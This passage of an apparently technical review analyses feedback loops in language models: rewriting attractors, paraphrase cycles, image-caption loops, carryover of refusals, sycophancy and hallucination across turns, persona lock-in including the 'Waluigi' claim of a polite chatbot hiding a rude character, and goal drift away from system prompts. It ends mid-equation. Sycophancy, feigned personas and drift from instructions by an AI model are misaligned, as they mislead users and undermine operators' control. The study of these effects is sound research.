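The "continue" and "rephrase" prompts differ in many ways besides how much freedom they give the model. To test the effect of freedom alone, Perez and colleagues kept the "take inspiration" prompt and asked the smaller Llama for changes that were very minor, small, moderate, notable or radical. Attraction grew stronger as the requested changes grew larger, for every property except length. Higher temperature also strengthened attraction under "rephrase" and "take inspiration", but not under "continue", where the model was already free to write almost anything.

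This makes sense if φ reflects how much of the old text the task requires the model to keep. The model fills in the rest from its own habits, which are the same in every round. The idea predicts which of two instructions will pull harder, but not where the text will end up under either one.

Instruction training changes both where the text settles and how strongly it is pulled there. Perez and colleagues compared the base versions of Mixtral and the larger Llama, trained only to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions settled on shorter and more difficult texts. Their pull toward a settled level was stronger for toxicity and weaker for difficulty.

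Some chains never settled smoothly. In one chain of continuations about making Chinese chess accessible, Mistral-7B went from 12 hashtags to 283 in a single generation. By generation 45 it was writing little except hashtags with short descriptions. Perez and colleagues liken this to the collapse of models retrained on their own output, although retraining alters a model's weights and here only the text changes. They removed the hashtags before their main analysis, so the smooth averages for this model leave out its most abrupt behaviour.

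### Paraphrases that take turns

A steady score can hide a text that is still changing. Wang and colleagues tracked the wording itself. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, and measured how far each version was from the version two rounds earlier. Their distance d is the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With M rounds, the *2-periodicity* score is

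τ = 1 − [d(T3, T1) + d(T4, T2) + … + d(TM, TM−2)] / (M − 2).

If every text exactly matches the one two rounds earlier, τ is 1. The English scores ran from 0.60 for the larger Llama to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. These scores correspond to average two-round distances of 0.40 to 0.14, which are small compared with the distance of about 0.68 between an ordinary paraphrase and its source.

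A text that stopped changing would also have a τ of 1, so a high τ alone does not show a cycle. The distances between all pairs of rounds do show one, because odd-numbered versions resemble one another, as do even-numbered ones, and the two groups differ. The repeats are close but not always exact. In one example about the American filibuster, rounds 7 and 9 differ only in the word "simple", which the model added in round 8 and then kept.

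The alternation is hard to disrupt:

- **Temperature.** Raising it from 0.6 to 1.5 made successive versions differ more, but the two-step pattern persisted. Higher settings produced nonsense.
- **Prompts.** Picking one of four prompts at random each round left the pattern in place. A long prompt that demanded varied vocabulary and syntax lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67.
- **Models.** The pattern also survived when GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Llama took turns.
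- **Edits.** Changing 5% of the text after every round lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73 when the edits were synonyms, and to 0.62 when they swapped words around.

The last of these is close to the disturbance test for an attractor. The cycle largely survives repeated disturbances, so "limit cycle" is a reasonable name for it.

But the procedure itself favours repetition. In each round the program generated ten candidates and kept the most likely one, which makes the loop nearly deterministic. Any deterministic rule on a finite set of texts must end in a cycle, so finding a cycle of some length is to be expected. With N possible texts, a run of N + 1 must contain a repeat, and the texts that followed the first occurrence then follow again in the same order.

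Wang and colleagues see a cycle of two within 15 rounds, and its short length and early start both need explaining. If a sentence had a million possible paraphrases and a fixed rule sent each one to another chosen at random, a typical chain would run for about 600 rounds before entering a cycle about 600 rounds long.

### Does invertibility explain the cycle?

Their explanation is that paraphrasing is invertible. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is a paraphrase of B, so paraphrasing B can always lead back to A.

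The rewriting rule cannot be strictly invertible. An invertible rule never sends two different texts to the same text, so on a finite set it can only move texts around cycles. Every text, including the human original, would eventually return, and no text could start outside a cycle and converge to it. In the experiment, the original wording does not return. Wang and colleagues also found that a model had difficulty reconstructing each text from its successor in the early rounds but could do so easily later. The rule thus looks invertible only once the chain has reached the cycle, because there it goes back and forth between the same texts.

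On a looser reading, going back is always allowed, but so is going on to a third paraphrase and then a fourth.

A ranking of wordings would explain more. Suppose a model ranks the wordings of a given meaning A, B, C and so on, and always writes the highest-ranked one that differs from its input. From almost any start, the chain goes to A, then B, then back to A. It enters this cycle of period two immediately, even if the rewriting step isn't invertible.

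This account also predicts that a model shown its last two versions and required to avoid both should go from A to B to C and back to A. Wang and colleagues ran this experiment to see whether extra history would break the cycle, and they found a period of three. The account also fits their finding that the cycle weakened when they kept a random candidate or the least likely one. Someone who asks a chatbot for one paraphrase at a time gets a random draw, so the published scores probably overstate how strongly ordinary use would cycle. The cycle could survive alternating between models if they assign high probability to similar texts. Consistent with this, other models' texts became more and more predictable to the smaller Llama over the rounds.

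Nobody has yet tested the ranking account directly. One test would be to start chains from several human wordings of the same sentence. If the account is right, the chains should all end up alternating between the same two versions.

Wang and colleagues support invertibility with four more tasks, on which τ ranges from 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style to 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese. In both of these tasks the instruction alternates, so a two-step pattern is built in, and τ shows only that a round trip changes little. Polishing (0.86) and simplifying (0.83) are more informative because the instruction stays the same. But neither is obviously invertible, as simplifying a simple text, for example, does not bring back the complicated one.

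Paraphrase cycles also help explain why Perez and colleagues found weak attraction under "rephrase". Each source text seems to end up alternating between its own two wordings, which keep most of its meaning. Each meaning would then have its own basin, so a cheerful text and a gloomy one can both settle quickly without becoming more alike.

### One prompt that holds, one that scatters

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) compared two prompts in a loop that feeds each output back to the same model. Both runs lasted 50 steps and started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." Under one prompt, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning exactly. Under the other, it had to write a one-sentence summary and then an abstract negation of the main idea.

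Tacheny compared the outputs by the similarity of their embeddings, rescaled to match human judgements. Under the rewriting prompt, each sentence's similarity to the previous one was between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. Under the negation prompt, step-to-step similarity fluctuated, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. He calls the first loop *contractive*, meaning that it eventually stays within one cluster of similar texts, and the second *exploratory*.

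The contrast is plain, but the claim that the first loop found an attractor is weaker. The number of clusters it visited depends on how wide a cluster may be. It visited five at the smallest of three radii, two at the middle one and one at the largest. That single cluster contains the starting sentence, so at the largest radius the run never had to converge. At the smallest radius, the spread within clusters falls from 0.065 to 0.040, stays there for the third cluster, then rises to 0.097 and ends at 0.080, although Tacheny says it falls steadily.

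The full transcript suggests slow drift. The sentence grows from 11 words to 27. Emotion, which the original does not mention, first appears at step 20 and is in every version from step 24 on. By the last step, "generations" has become "time zones". Similarity to the original could stay at 0.75 during such drift, because it measures distance but not direction.

Tacheny reports no oscillation, which seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' findings, but his transcript shows the model alternating between "bridge cultural divides" and "transcend cultural boundaries" at every step from 3 to 13. Embeddings barely separate phrases with the same meaning, so his measure would miss the switch. The pattern breaks at step 14. Tacheny sampled one output at random at each step instead of taking the most likely of ten, and Wang and colleagues' results on selection suggest that a cycle would break more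 easily under those conditions.

The negation loop doesn't fit the invertibility explanation well. Negating a statement twice should return the original, but two steps of the loop didn't, presumably because summarising and abstraction discarded too much along the way. The loop may still have a long-run pattern, since unrelated sentences drawn from a stable but very broad distribution would look the same as its output.

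Tacheny concludes from these two runs that the prompt, not the model, controls which kind of behaviour appears. Both runs used the same model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, so they show that the prompt matters but can't rule out that the model does too.

### Pictures and captions

Some loops convert the text to another medium and back in every round. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, and LLaVA's description of the picture became the next prompt. They ran 700 loops for 100 rounds each, with varied opening prompts and seven temperature settings. The loops ended in just 12 dominant motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, which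 Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music".

A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, so the generator has to fill in the rest. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes the effect in short loops. When a loop began with the prompt "a happy day", the generator added details that the prompt did not specify, the caption recorded them, and the next picture added more. Loops that began with a picture stayed closer to their starting point, because a picture specifies far more than a phrase does. Over 100 rounds, the added details can replace the original ones. This replacement resembles convergence to a prior in iterated learning, and Hintze and colleagues compare their result to human cultural transmission.

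*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports "rapid convergence" in a similar loop because the similarity between consecutive images is generally above 0.75 from the second round on. Its main experiments then use a single round. But similarity between consecutive images measures how much the loop changes each round, so a high value doesn't show that the loop has settled. A cosine similarity of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, and two such turns in the same direction reduce the similarity to the starting image to about 0.12. Even at 0.95 per step, five steps in the same direction reduce it to about zero.

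Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, a press release on the study by Hintze and colleagues, reports the same convergence with four image generators and four describers. In longer loops of up to 1,000 rounds, the images became consistent after about 100, but some loops suddenly switched to another stock motif several hundred rounds later.

The late switches resemble those of the two-state Markov chain that rarely leaves its current state. If a loop switches once every 500 rounds on average, 82% of runs lasting 100 further rounds will contain no switch, so each motif will look permanent.

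Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training images, which reflect what people like to photograph. So far, this explanation has been applied to the lighthouses only after they appeared. A researcher could test it by counting how common each kind of scene is in the training data, predicting the long-run share of time the loops will spend on each motif, and then running them.

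## How earlier turns make later turns alike

A conversation, unlike a rewriting loop, keeps all its earlier turns, so a refusal or a mistake at turn 3 is still part of the input at turn 20. Its effect on later turns may fade or build up into lock-in.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured carryover for three behaviours: refusals, wrong answers (which the paper calls hallucinations) and sycophancy (tested as going along with a user's misplaced doubt or confidence). The researchers used three open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters and two sets of questions for each behaviour. They ran 100 conversations with each model on each question set, asking one question after another for 20 turns, and a program marked whether each reply showed the behaviour.

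### A chain with two states

The state here is simply whether the latest reply showed the behaviour, which gives the same two-state chain that Griffiths and Kalish solved. Let a be the probability that an ordinary answer follows a refusal, and b the probability that a refusal follows an ordinary answer. Simhi and colleagues add up the two probabilities of staying put, which gives the *trace* of the chain's transition matrix:

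trace = (1 − a) + (1 − b) = 1 + λ2, where λ2 = 1 − a − b.

This chain's retention factor φ is the matrix's second eigenvalue, λ2. It equals (1 − a) − b, where 1 − a is the chance of a refusal after a refusal and b is the chance of a refusal after an ordinary answer. Without carryover from one turn to the next, these chances are equal, so λ2 is 0 and the trace is 1.

The probabilities and traces below are averages over the three models, and the half-lives follow from λ2.

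| Behaviour and question set | Chance after a reply that showed it | Chance after a reply that did not | Trace | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.2 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 0.30 | 1.59 | 1.3 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 0.55 | 0.23 | 1.33 | 0.6 |
| Sycophancy, user is sure of a wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1.14 | 0.4 |
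| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.13 | 0.3 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1.12 | 0.3 |

The 0.74 for Natural Questions in the first column comes mostly from the questions being hard, since the models also hallucinated 62% of the time after a correct answer. Simhi and colleagues instead take it as a sign that hallucinations strongly reinforce later ones.

SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model arguably should refuse, gives one of the largest effects. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.33, the long-run share of refusals is 0.33/0.43, or 77%. The retention factor is 0.57 and the half-life is 1.2 turns, so only 6% of a refusal's effect is left after five turns, although the paper's subtitle describes the effect as a trap.

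A run of refusals lasts 1/0.10 = 10 turns on average, half the length of a conversation, but some of that length would occur without any carryover. A model that refused 77% of requests at random would have runs averaging 4.3 turns.

A chain like this cannot lock in, because every sufficiently long run spends 77% of its turns refusing, however it began. For lock-in, earlier turns would have to keep their influence, as earlier draws do in the bag of balls from the first section. There, drawing red rather than blue last time raises the chance of red by 0.33. If the last draw was red, having drawn red rather than blue before it raises the chance by 0.25. If the last two draws were both red, having drawn red rather than blue before them raises it by 0.20. Simhi and colleagues made the same comparison in their conversations and found that the effect dropped sharply after the first step, though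 the second and third steps still had some influence. This looks much more like fading carryover than lock-in.

### Similar questions give similar answers

Even the fading carryover may come from the similarity of neighbouring questions rather than from the influence of earlier answers. Simhi and colleagues wanted their conversations to stay on topic, so they followed each question with the most similar unused one. A model that refuses one question about explosives will probably refuse the next one too, whether or not the first refusal is in its context.

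How much could this explain? Suppose 70% of the questions come from topics on which the model refuses 95% of the time, and 30% from topics on which it refuses 22% of the time. Neighbouring questions always share a topic, and the model ignores everything except the current question. The overall refusal rate is 73%. The chance of a refusal after a refusal is

(0.7 × 0.95² + 0.3 × 0.22²) / 0.731 = 0.88,

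and by the same reasoning the chance of an answer after an answer is 0.69. The trace is 1.57. A model with no memory at all can therefore reproduce the SORRY-Bench result almost exactly. It would produce some dependence on the second and third steps back as well, because several past refusals are better evidence about the topic than one.

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the traces fell nearly to 1. They conclude that carryover needs a coherent conversation, but shuffling would also have removed the effect if similar questions alone had produced it.

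They also ran a more useful control, on the Llama model only. They cut the pool to 200 questions so that the same question came up in several conversations, then compared the replies to it after a turn that showed the behaviour and after one that did not. Adding the two reported probabilities gives a trace for each question set. (The row labels in their table look swapped, but the sum is the same either way.)

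| Question set | Similar questions in sequence | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is sure of a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
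| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

In the control, the retention factor for refusal drops from nearly 0.6 to 0.17 on one question set and 0.05 on the other. This is inconsistent with the main results, although Simhi and colleagues describe the control as consistent with them. The factor falls much less for sycophancy, and refusal no longer stands out as the behaviour with the most carryover. The comparison is rough, since the last column covers one model and the others average three.

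Earlier turns clearly have some effect on later replies. The models always wrote their most likely reply, so any change in the reply to a repeated question should come from the earlier turns. But such changes were uncommon. In the main conversations, Llama gave mixed replies to 10% of the repeated SORRY-Bench questions and 16% of those from Do-Not-Answer. When users doubted a right answer, the figure was 33%.

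### What the angle measures

The "trap" in the subtitle refers to a second measurement, made inside the models. Simhi and colleagues recorded the network's activations at the first token of each reply, averaged them separately for replies with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 pairings of model and question set, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78. Simhi and colleagues interpret this to mean that a wide gap between the two states makes it hard for a conversation to move from one to the other.

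Shuffling the conversations barely changed the angles, yet the traces fell nearly to 1, so a wide angle evidently doesn't hold a conversation in place. It may only show that the network represents refusals and answers very differently, which is unsurprising at the first token because refusals often open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

Simhi and colleagues also found that when a conversation did switch states, the activations turned through only 77% of the angle on average, as though part of the old state remained. If this remnant caused carryover, it should be largest where carryover is strongest. But the activations turned through 94% of the angle on SORRY-Bench and only about half on TriviaQA, where there is hardly any carryover. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their results on switching are mixed and that they have not demonstrated causation.

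Deleting a model's earlier replies tests more directly whether they matter. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models can often maintain comparable quality without them. In one example, a user who had received code for one method of plotting data asked for another, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the first method and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes the same problem when a user reveals a task bit by bit. An early misreading stays in the transcript and biases later replies, and omitting the model's replies recovers much of the lost accuracy.

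These deletions show that old replies can cause new errors, but not how much of the effect comes from repeating a behaviour, because deleting a reply also removes everything else in it. Replacing a refusal with an answer to the same question, while leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged, would isolate the effect of repetition.

### Inferring who is speaking

One possible reason why earlier replies might have a cumulative effect is that they are evidence about who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during their initial training, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Such a model has to use the transcript, including its own past replies, to infer which character it is continuing.

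Take two personas. The warm one gives a warm reply 80% of the time and the cold one 20% of the time. Let p be the probability that the speaker is the warm persona, given everything so far. The word "belief" below means only this number. The predicted chance of a warm reply is

m = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p).

If the next reply is warm, Bayes' rule changes the belief to 0.8p/m. If it is cold, the belief becomes 0.2p/(1 − m). Now suppose the model draws the reply from its own prediction, so that a warm reply really does appear with probability m. The average new belief is

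m × 0.8p/m + (1 − m) × 0.2p/(1 − m) = 0.8p + 0.2p = p.

On average, then, the belief doesn't move. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*. The result doesn't depend on the 80% and 20%, because the probabilities of a persona's possible replies always add up to 1. It holds for any coherent predictor, meaning here one that updates by Bayes' rule and draws its replies from its own predictions.

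Single runs behave quite differently from the average. Starting at p = 0.5, the belief moves to 0.8 or 0.2 after one reply. From 0.8 it moves to 0.94 or back to 0.5. Because the evidence stays in the transcript, the belief in each run eventually approaches certainty in one persona, and half the runs end up warm. This is lock-in, but it makes no outcome more likely than it was at the start. The bag of balls behaves similarly because its share of red is also a martingale.

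### A limit on drift

The martingale property also limits how often an unlikely persona can take over. If the belief in a persona starts at 10%, the probability that it ever reaches 90% is at most 1/9, or about 11%.

If each run stops when its belief reaches 90% and the others continue for any number of turns, the average belief over all runs is still 10%. If a share s of the runs stopped at 90% or above, those runs contribute at least 0.9s to the average, and the rest contribute at least zero. So 0.9s is at most 0.1, and s is at most about 11%.

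The limit applies to conversations of any length and to any persona. If belief in a persona rose from 10% to 90% in 300 out of 1,000 conversations, coherent inference alone could not explain it. To use the limit, though, a researcher has to estimate the starting belief before running the conversations. Otherwise, someone could always explain the result afterwards by claiming that the belief had started at 30%.

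Average *behaviour* can drift even when average belief does not, if a persona acts differently over time. For example, a con man might be charming for 30 turns and then ask for money. Until then, he and an honest friend write the same things, so the belief that the speaker is a con man stays at 10%. At turn 31, the speaker asks for money in one run in ten. A plot of average behaviour shows a sudden drop, but the share of affected runs is the 10% expected from the start.

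For beliefs to drift in one direction on average, the text that enters the transcript must differ systematically from the model's own predictions. Suppose the model predicts a warm reply with probability m, but a warm reply actually appears with probability m + δ. If the belief would be p(warm) after a warm reply and p(cold) after a cold one, its average change in one turn is

δ × [p(warm) − p(cold)].

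In the example that starts at 50%, an excess of five percentage points raises the average belief by three points (0.05 × 0.6) in the first turn.

Many systems sample at a temperature below 1, which has this effect because it sharpens the distribution, making likely choices more likely. With p = 0.6, the predicted chance of a warm reply is 0.56. If the program treats the reply as a single choice, a temperature of 0.5 raises this chance to 0.62, and the average belief rises from 0.60 to 0.63 in one turn. A program that always takes the most likely reply would make every run warm, when only 60% should be. Real systems sharpen each token separately, so the sizes of these effects will differ. In this example, sharpening strengthens whichever persona is already ahead. It could help explain why conversations converge on a model's default character, but it is a poor explanation for the rise of an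 unlikely one.

Miscalibration can favour an unlikely persona. If training has rewarded warm replies, a model may produce them more often than the persona inferred from the conversation would. In later turns, those replies become evidence that the persona is warm. A user can also bias the conversation by consistently writing as if to a cold persona, which keeps adding evidence for one.

### The Waluigi claim

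The best-known argument that personas drift in a particular direction appears in Nardo's online essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo first claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) formalizes this claim by treating the trained model as a combination of several personas.

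The second claim, the one that uses the word "attractor", is about conversations. Suppose a chatbot has been polite so far. It might be a polite character (a luigi) or a rude one pretending to be polite (a waluigi). A single rude reply rules out the luigi, who would never write it, but polite replies can't rule out the waluigi, who could write them too. Every turn therefore carries some risk of an irreversible collapse into the waluigi, and Nardo concludes that a long enough conversation will end there.

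This conclusion doesn't follow for a coherent predictor. If the predictor initially gives the waluigi a 10% probability, a rude reply can appear in at most 10% of runs, because the other 90% come from a character who never writes one. The risk of a rude reply at each turn shrinks as polite replies accumulate.

Commenters on the essay made this objection with a simple example. Luigi always writes A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal chance, and each starts with a probability of 50%. Every A halves the odds of Waluigi, so after ten A's in a row his probability is 1/1025. At the start, the chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, the same as Waluigi's initial probability.

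Other commenters replied that a model can read only a limited amount of text. If its context window holds ten turns, the probability it assigns to Waluigi can never fall below 1/1025, so the chance of a B at each turn never falls below 1/2050. If Waluigi also writes only B after his first B, every run eventually ends with Waluigi.

The reply is correct, but the wait can be very long. It averages about 2,000 turns in this example and about two million if the window holds 20 turns. A waluigi who slips less often is harder to rule out, so the wait can be shorter. If he slips once in 100 turns and the window holds 100, the first slip comes about 370 turns after the window fills. Most conversations end before the window fills, and until then the original limit applies.

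Nardo accepted part of the criticism in the comments, writing that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable" and that "attractor" might be the wrong term. A model could also get stuck in other ways, for example by repeating one word forever.

The essay's evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which turned rude in a number of published conversations and was never seen to turn polite again. A coherent predictor would show the same asymmetry. In the A-and-B example, the belief in Waluigi falls from 50% to 33% after an A, which happens three times in four, and rises to 100% after a B, so the average stays at 50%. To show that conversations eventually turn rude, one would need to know what share of all conversations did, which can't be learned from a list of examples of Bing behaving badly.

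### Do models update like this?

The argument so far assumes that language models treat earlier replies as evidence about a persona, and that their own replies match their predictions closely enough to keep the average belief constant.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the first. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were something it would say, after showing it up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. With N examples in view, their formula for the belief p in the persona is

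ln(p/(1 − p)) = β + γN^(1−α).

Here β is the starting log-odds, γ is the weight of the evidence, and an α above zero makes each further example count for less. A second intervention adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, which shifts the log-odds by a constant.

The formula predicts a slow start followed by a rapid change. For example, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, a belief in the persona that starts at 1% rises to 9% after five examples, 19% after ten, 50% after 21 and 85% after 40. Someone who tested this model with only five examples might wrongly conclude that it would not adopt the persona.

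The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities in cases left out of the fit. The predicted number of examples at which the persona takes over had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed number. The cases left out differed from the others in the strength of the added vector, but the fit had already used every context length, so these correlations don't show that a fit to short contexts can predict results in long ones.

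More importantly, the experimenters wrote every answer in the context, and every answer fitted the persona. The 11% limit doesn't apply, because the model didn't sample this text from its own predictions. Bigelow and colleagues show that a model shifts a lot when someone else supplies consistent evidence. The second assumption is that the model would generate such evidence itself.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested that assumption on simple data. In one experiment, each model was given 50 results from a biased coin and continued the series, reading its own made-up results as it went. For a Bayesian predictor, the average result at each later position should equal its first prediction. Over 25 further results, most of the models stayed within the range expected of such a predictor, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins.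 Departures were more common over 100 further results.

The models did worse on harder data. When the series consisted of draws from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the martingale property within 50 steps. In a task that described symptoms and diseases in words, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly departed from it.

Falck and colleagues point out that small failures add up. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They also suggest that instruction training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coin task than the largest GPT-3. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and a coin toss is very different from a paragraph of conversation. Still, the experiment closely resembles a model talking to itself, and the average moved with no outside influence. However,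 the movement this kind of test can detect may be far too small to replace one persona with another.

*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a measure that would suit real conversations. It takes a model's stated belief before and after a stretch of reasoning or new evidence, and fits a straight line relating the change in belief to the starting belief. The slope is zero for a coherent predictor, because the starting belief doesn't predict the direction of the next change. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the paper calls entrenchment.

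Researchers can also use the same line to detect pull. Under the linear model from the first section, the change in a score is c − (1 − φ)x, so its slope against the present score is −(1 − φ), or −0.2 when φ = 0.8. For changes in a persona score from one turn to the next, a negative slope would suggest pull toward a common level, a slope near zero would fit coherent lock-in, and a positive slope would suggest something is amplifying early accidents. As in the rewriting chains, scoring errors can look like pull, so a researcher would need to score each turn at least twice to tell a weak pull from a noisy measurement.

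## Fading instructions and whether drift levels off

Most transcripts begin with a system prompt, which tells the chatbot how to behave. Models often follow it less closely as a conversation goes on, even though it usually stays in their input throughout. If its influence simply fades, behaviour should keep drifting until little of the assigned role remains, but if something pulls the model back toward its instructions, drift should level off with much of the role intact.

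### Eight rounds in 2024

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French," and had them talk for eight rounds. To test a speaker at a given round, they took the finished transcript up to that point, replaced the partner's last message with a fixed question, and had a short program score the answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The test questions were never added to the conversation, so they couldn't affect later rounds.

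In 200 conversations, with prompts drawn from a set of 100, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less and began to follow its partner's. It saw only the partner's replies, not the partner's prompt, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the transcript. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k held to its prompt better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

### Attention to the prompt

The explanation that Li and colleagues propose is *attention decay*. When a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier text) spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. Let π be the share that goes to the system prompt. If a head spread its weight evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t others would receive

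π = P/(P + t).

A 100-token prompt would receive 10% of the weight after 900 further tokens and 1% after 9,900. Unlike a deviation in the linear model, this share has no fixed half-life, because each halving takes as many new tokens as the whole transcript already contains.

Li and colleagues plotted π for one attention head in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, and found a different pattern. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply after the other speaker's text arrived. They acknowledge that this shows only that drift and falling attention occur together.

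Their remedy, *split-softmax*, replaces π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to compensate. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The method improved adherence to the prompt but lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test. At an equal loss of accuracy, it did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before user messages, although repetition worked better in later rounds.

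The success of the remedy is weak evidence for the explanation, since extra weight on an instruction would probably strengthen it whether or not attention had decayed. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) compared a boost that grows with the length of the text to a constant boost of the same average size. In conversations of several turns, the growing boost did no better. If decay were the main problem, a boost designed to offset it would probably have done better.

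Xiang also measured the fading inside the models by giving them the same human-written text after two different prompts. The difference between a model's activations in the two runs shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the length of the text. In trained models α was about 0.55 to 0.7, so halving the difference took a text 2.7 to 3.5 times as long. Xiang warns that attention weights are a misleading measure of this fading, because some tokens receive a lot of weight without carrying information about the prompt.

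Keeping the text fixed isolates the prompt's direct influence on the model, but it excludes the prompt's indirect influence through earlier replies. In a real conversation, a prompt to speak French produces French replies, and those replies can keep later ones in French even if the prompt has almost no direct influence left.

### What distance alone cannot explain

That second route may explain a result in *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue. Models followed early instructions at least as well in longer dialogues as in shorter ones when the transcript contained earlier assistant turns that already complied. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in AI agents, tested whether drift came from the number of tokens between the system message and the agent's later decisions. When distance was the only possible cause, almost every model drifted much less than in the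 original experiment, and drift barely grew with length. GPT-4o mini also kept to its goal better when continuing a record of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actions than when continuing a record of its own. In both studies, the transcript's content seems to have mattered more than its length.

Models can also fail to follow instructions that they can still reproduce. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced earlier instructions perfectly in 61% of cases and came close in most others, but had trouble following them. Drift can also result from an incomplete instruction. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-5-mini managed a budget in a simulation and drifted when the system prompt didn't explicitly say that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. When the prompt stated that requirement, the model consistently kept to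 its goal.

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) ran 50-turn conversations with 11 models. When users gave one constraint at the start, such as avoiding pronouns, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. The software dropped the oldest text once a conversation exceeded a model's context window, which may explain some of that fall. But accuracy fell by a similar 27% in a version where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% in either version.

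In another version, users replaced the constraint every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level at each replacement, then often fell faster than it had at the start. If attention were spread evenly over the transcript, accuracy should start lower after each replacement and fall more slowly. A constraint introduced at turn 41 would start with about a fortieth of the first constraint's initial share of attention. It would lose 18% of that share by turn 50, as the transcript grew by 22%, whereas the first constraint would lose 90% of its share between turns 1 and 10. The faster fall might come from carryover, since the transcript by then is full of replies that follow older constraints and not the current one.

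Not all newer models do better. *IHBench* (2026), which tests how voice agents recover from interruptions, found that task fulfilment declined as conversations got longer in 24 of 26 configurations. Only two models, GPT Realtime 1.5 and 2, showed no decline. An agent that starts at 80% would fall to 58% after 20 more user messages at the average rate for open-weight models, and to 74% at the average rate for closed models.

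### Drift as distance from GPT-4.1

The case for levelling off comes from Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*. They give a conversation to a test model and to a reference model, GPT-4.1, which they treat as a stand-in for behaviour consistent with the user's goal. Let q(y) and p(y) be the probabilities that the test model and the reference give to a possible next token y. Their measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

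D = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)).

D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. If the test model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and the reference model gives them 50% each, D is 0.37.

A small model's predictions differ from GPT-4.1's from the first message onward, whether or not the small model later drifts from the goal. A steady D may therefore reflect only a constant difference between the two models. D shows drift only if it changes, and in the more realistic of the two experiments it stayed within a fairly narrow range from early turns to late ones.

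Their model of how D changes is

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t),

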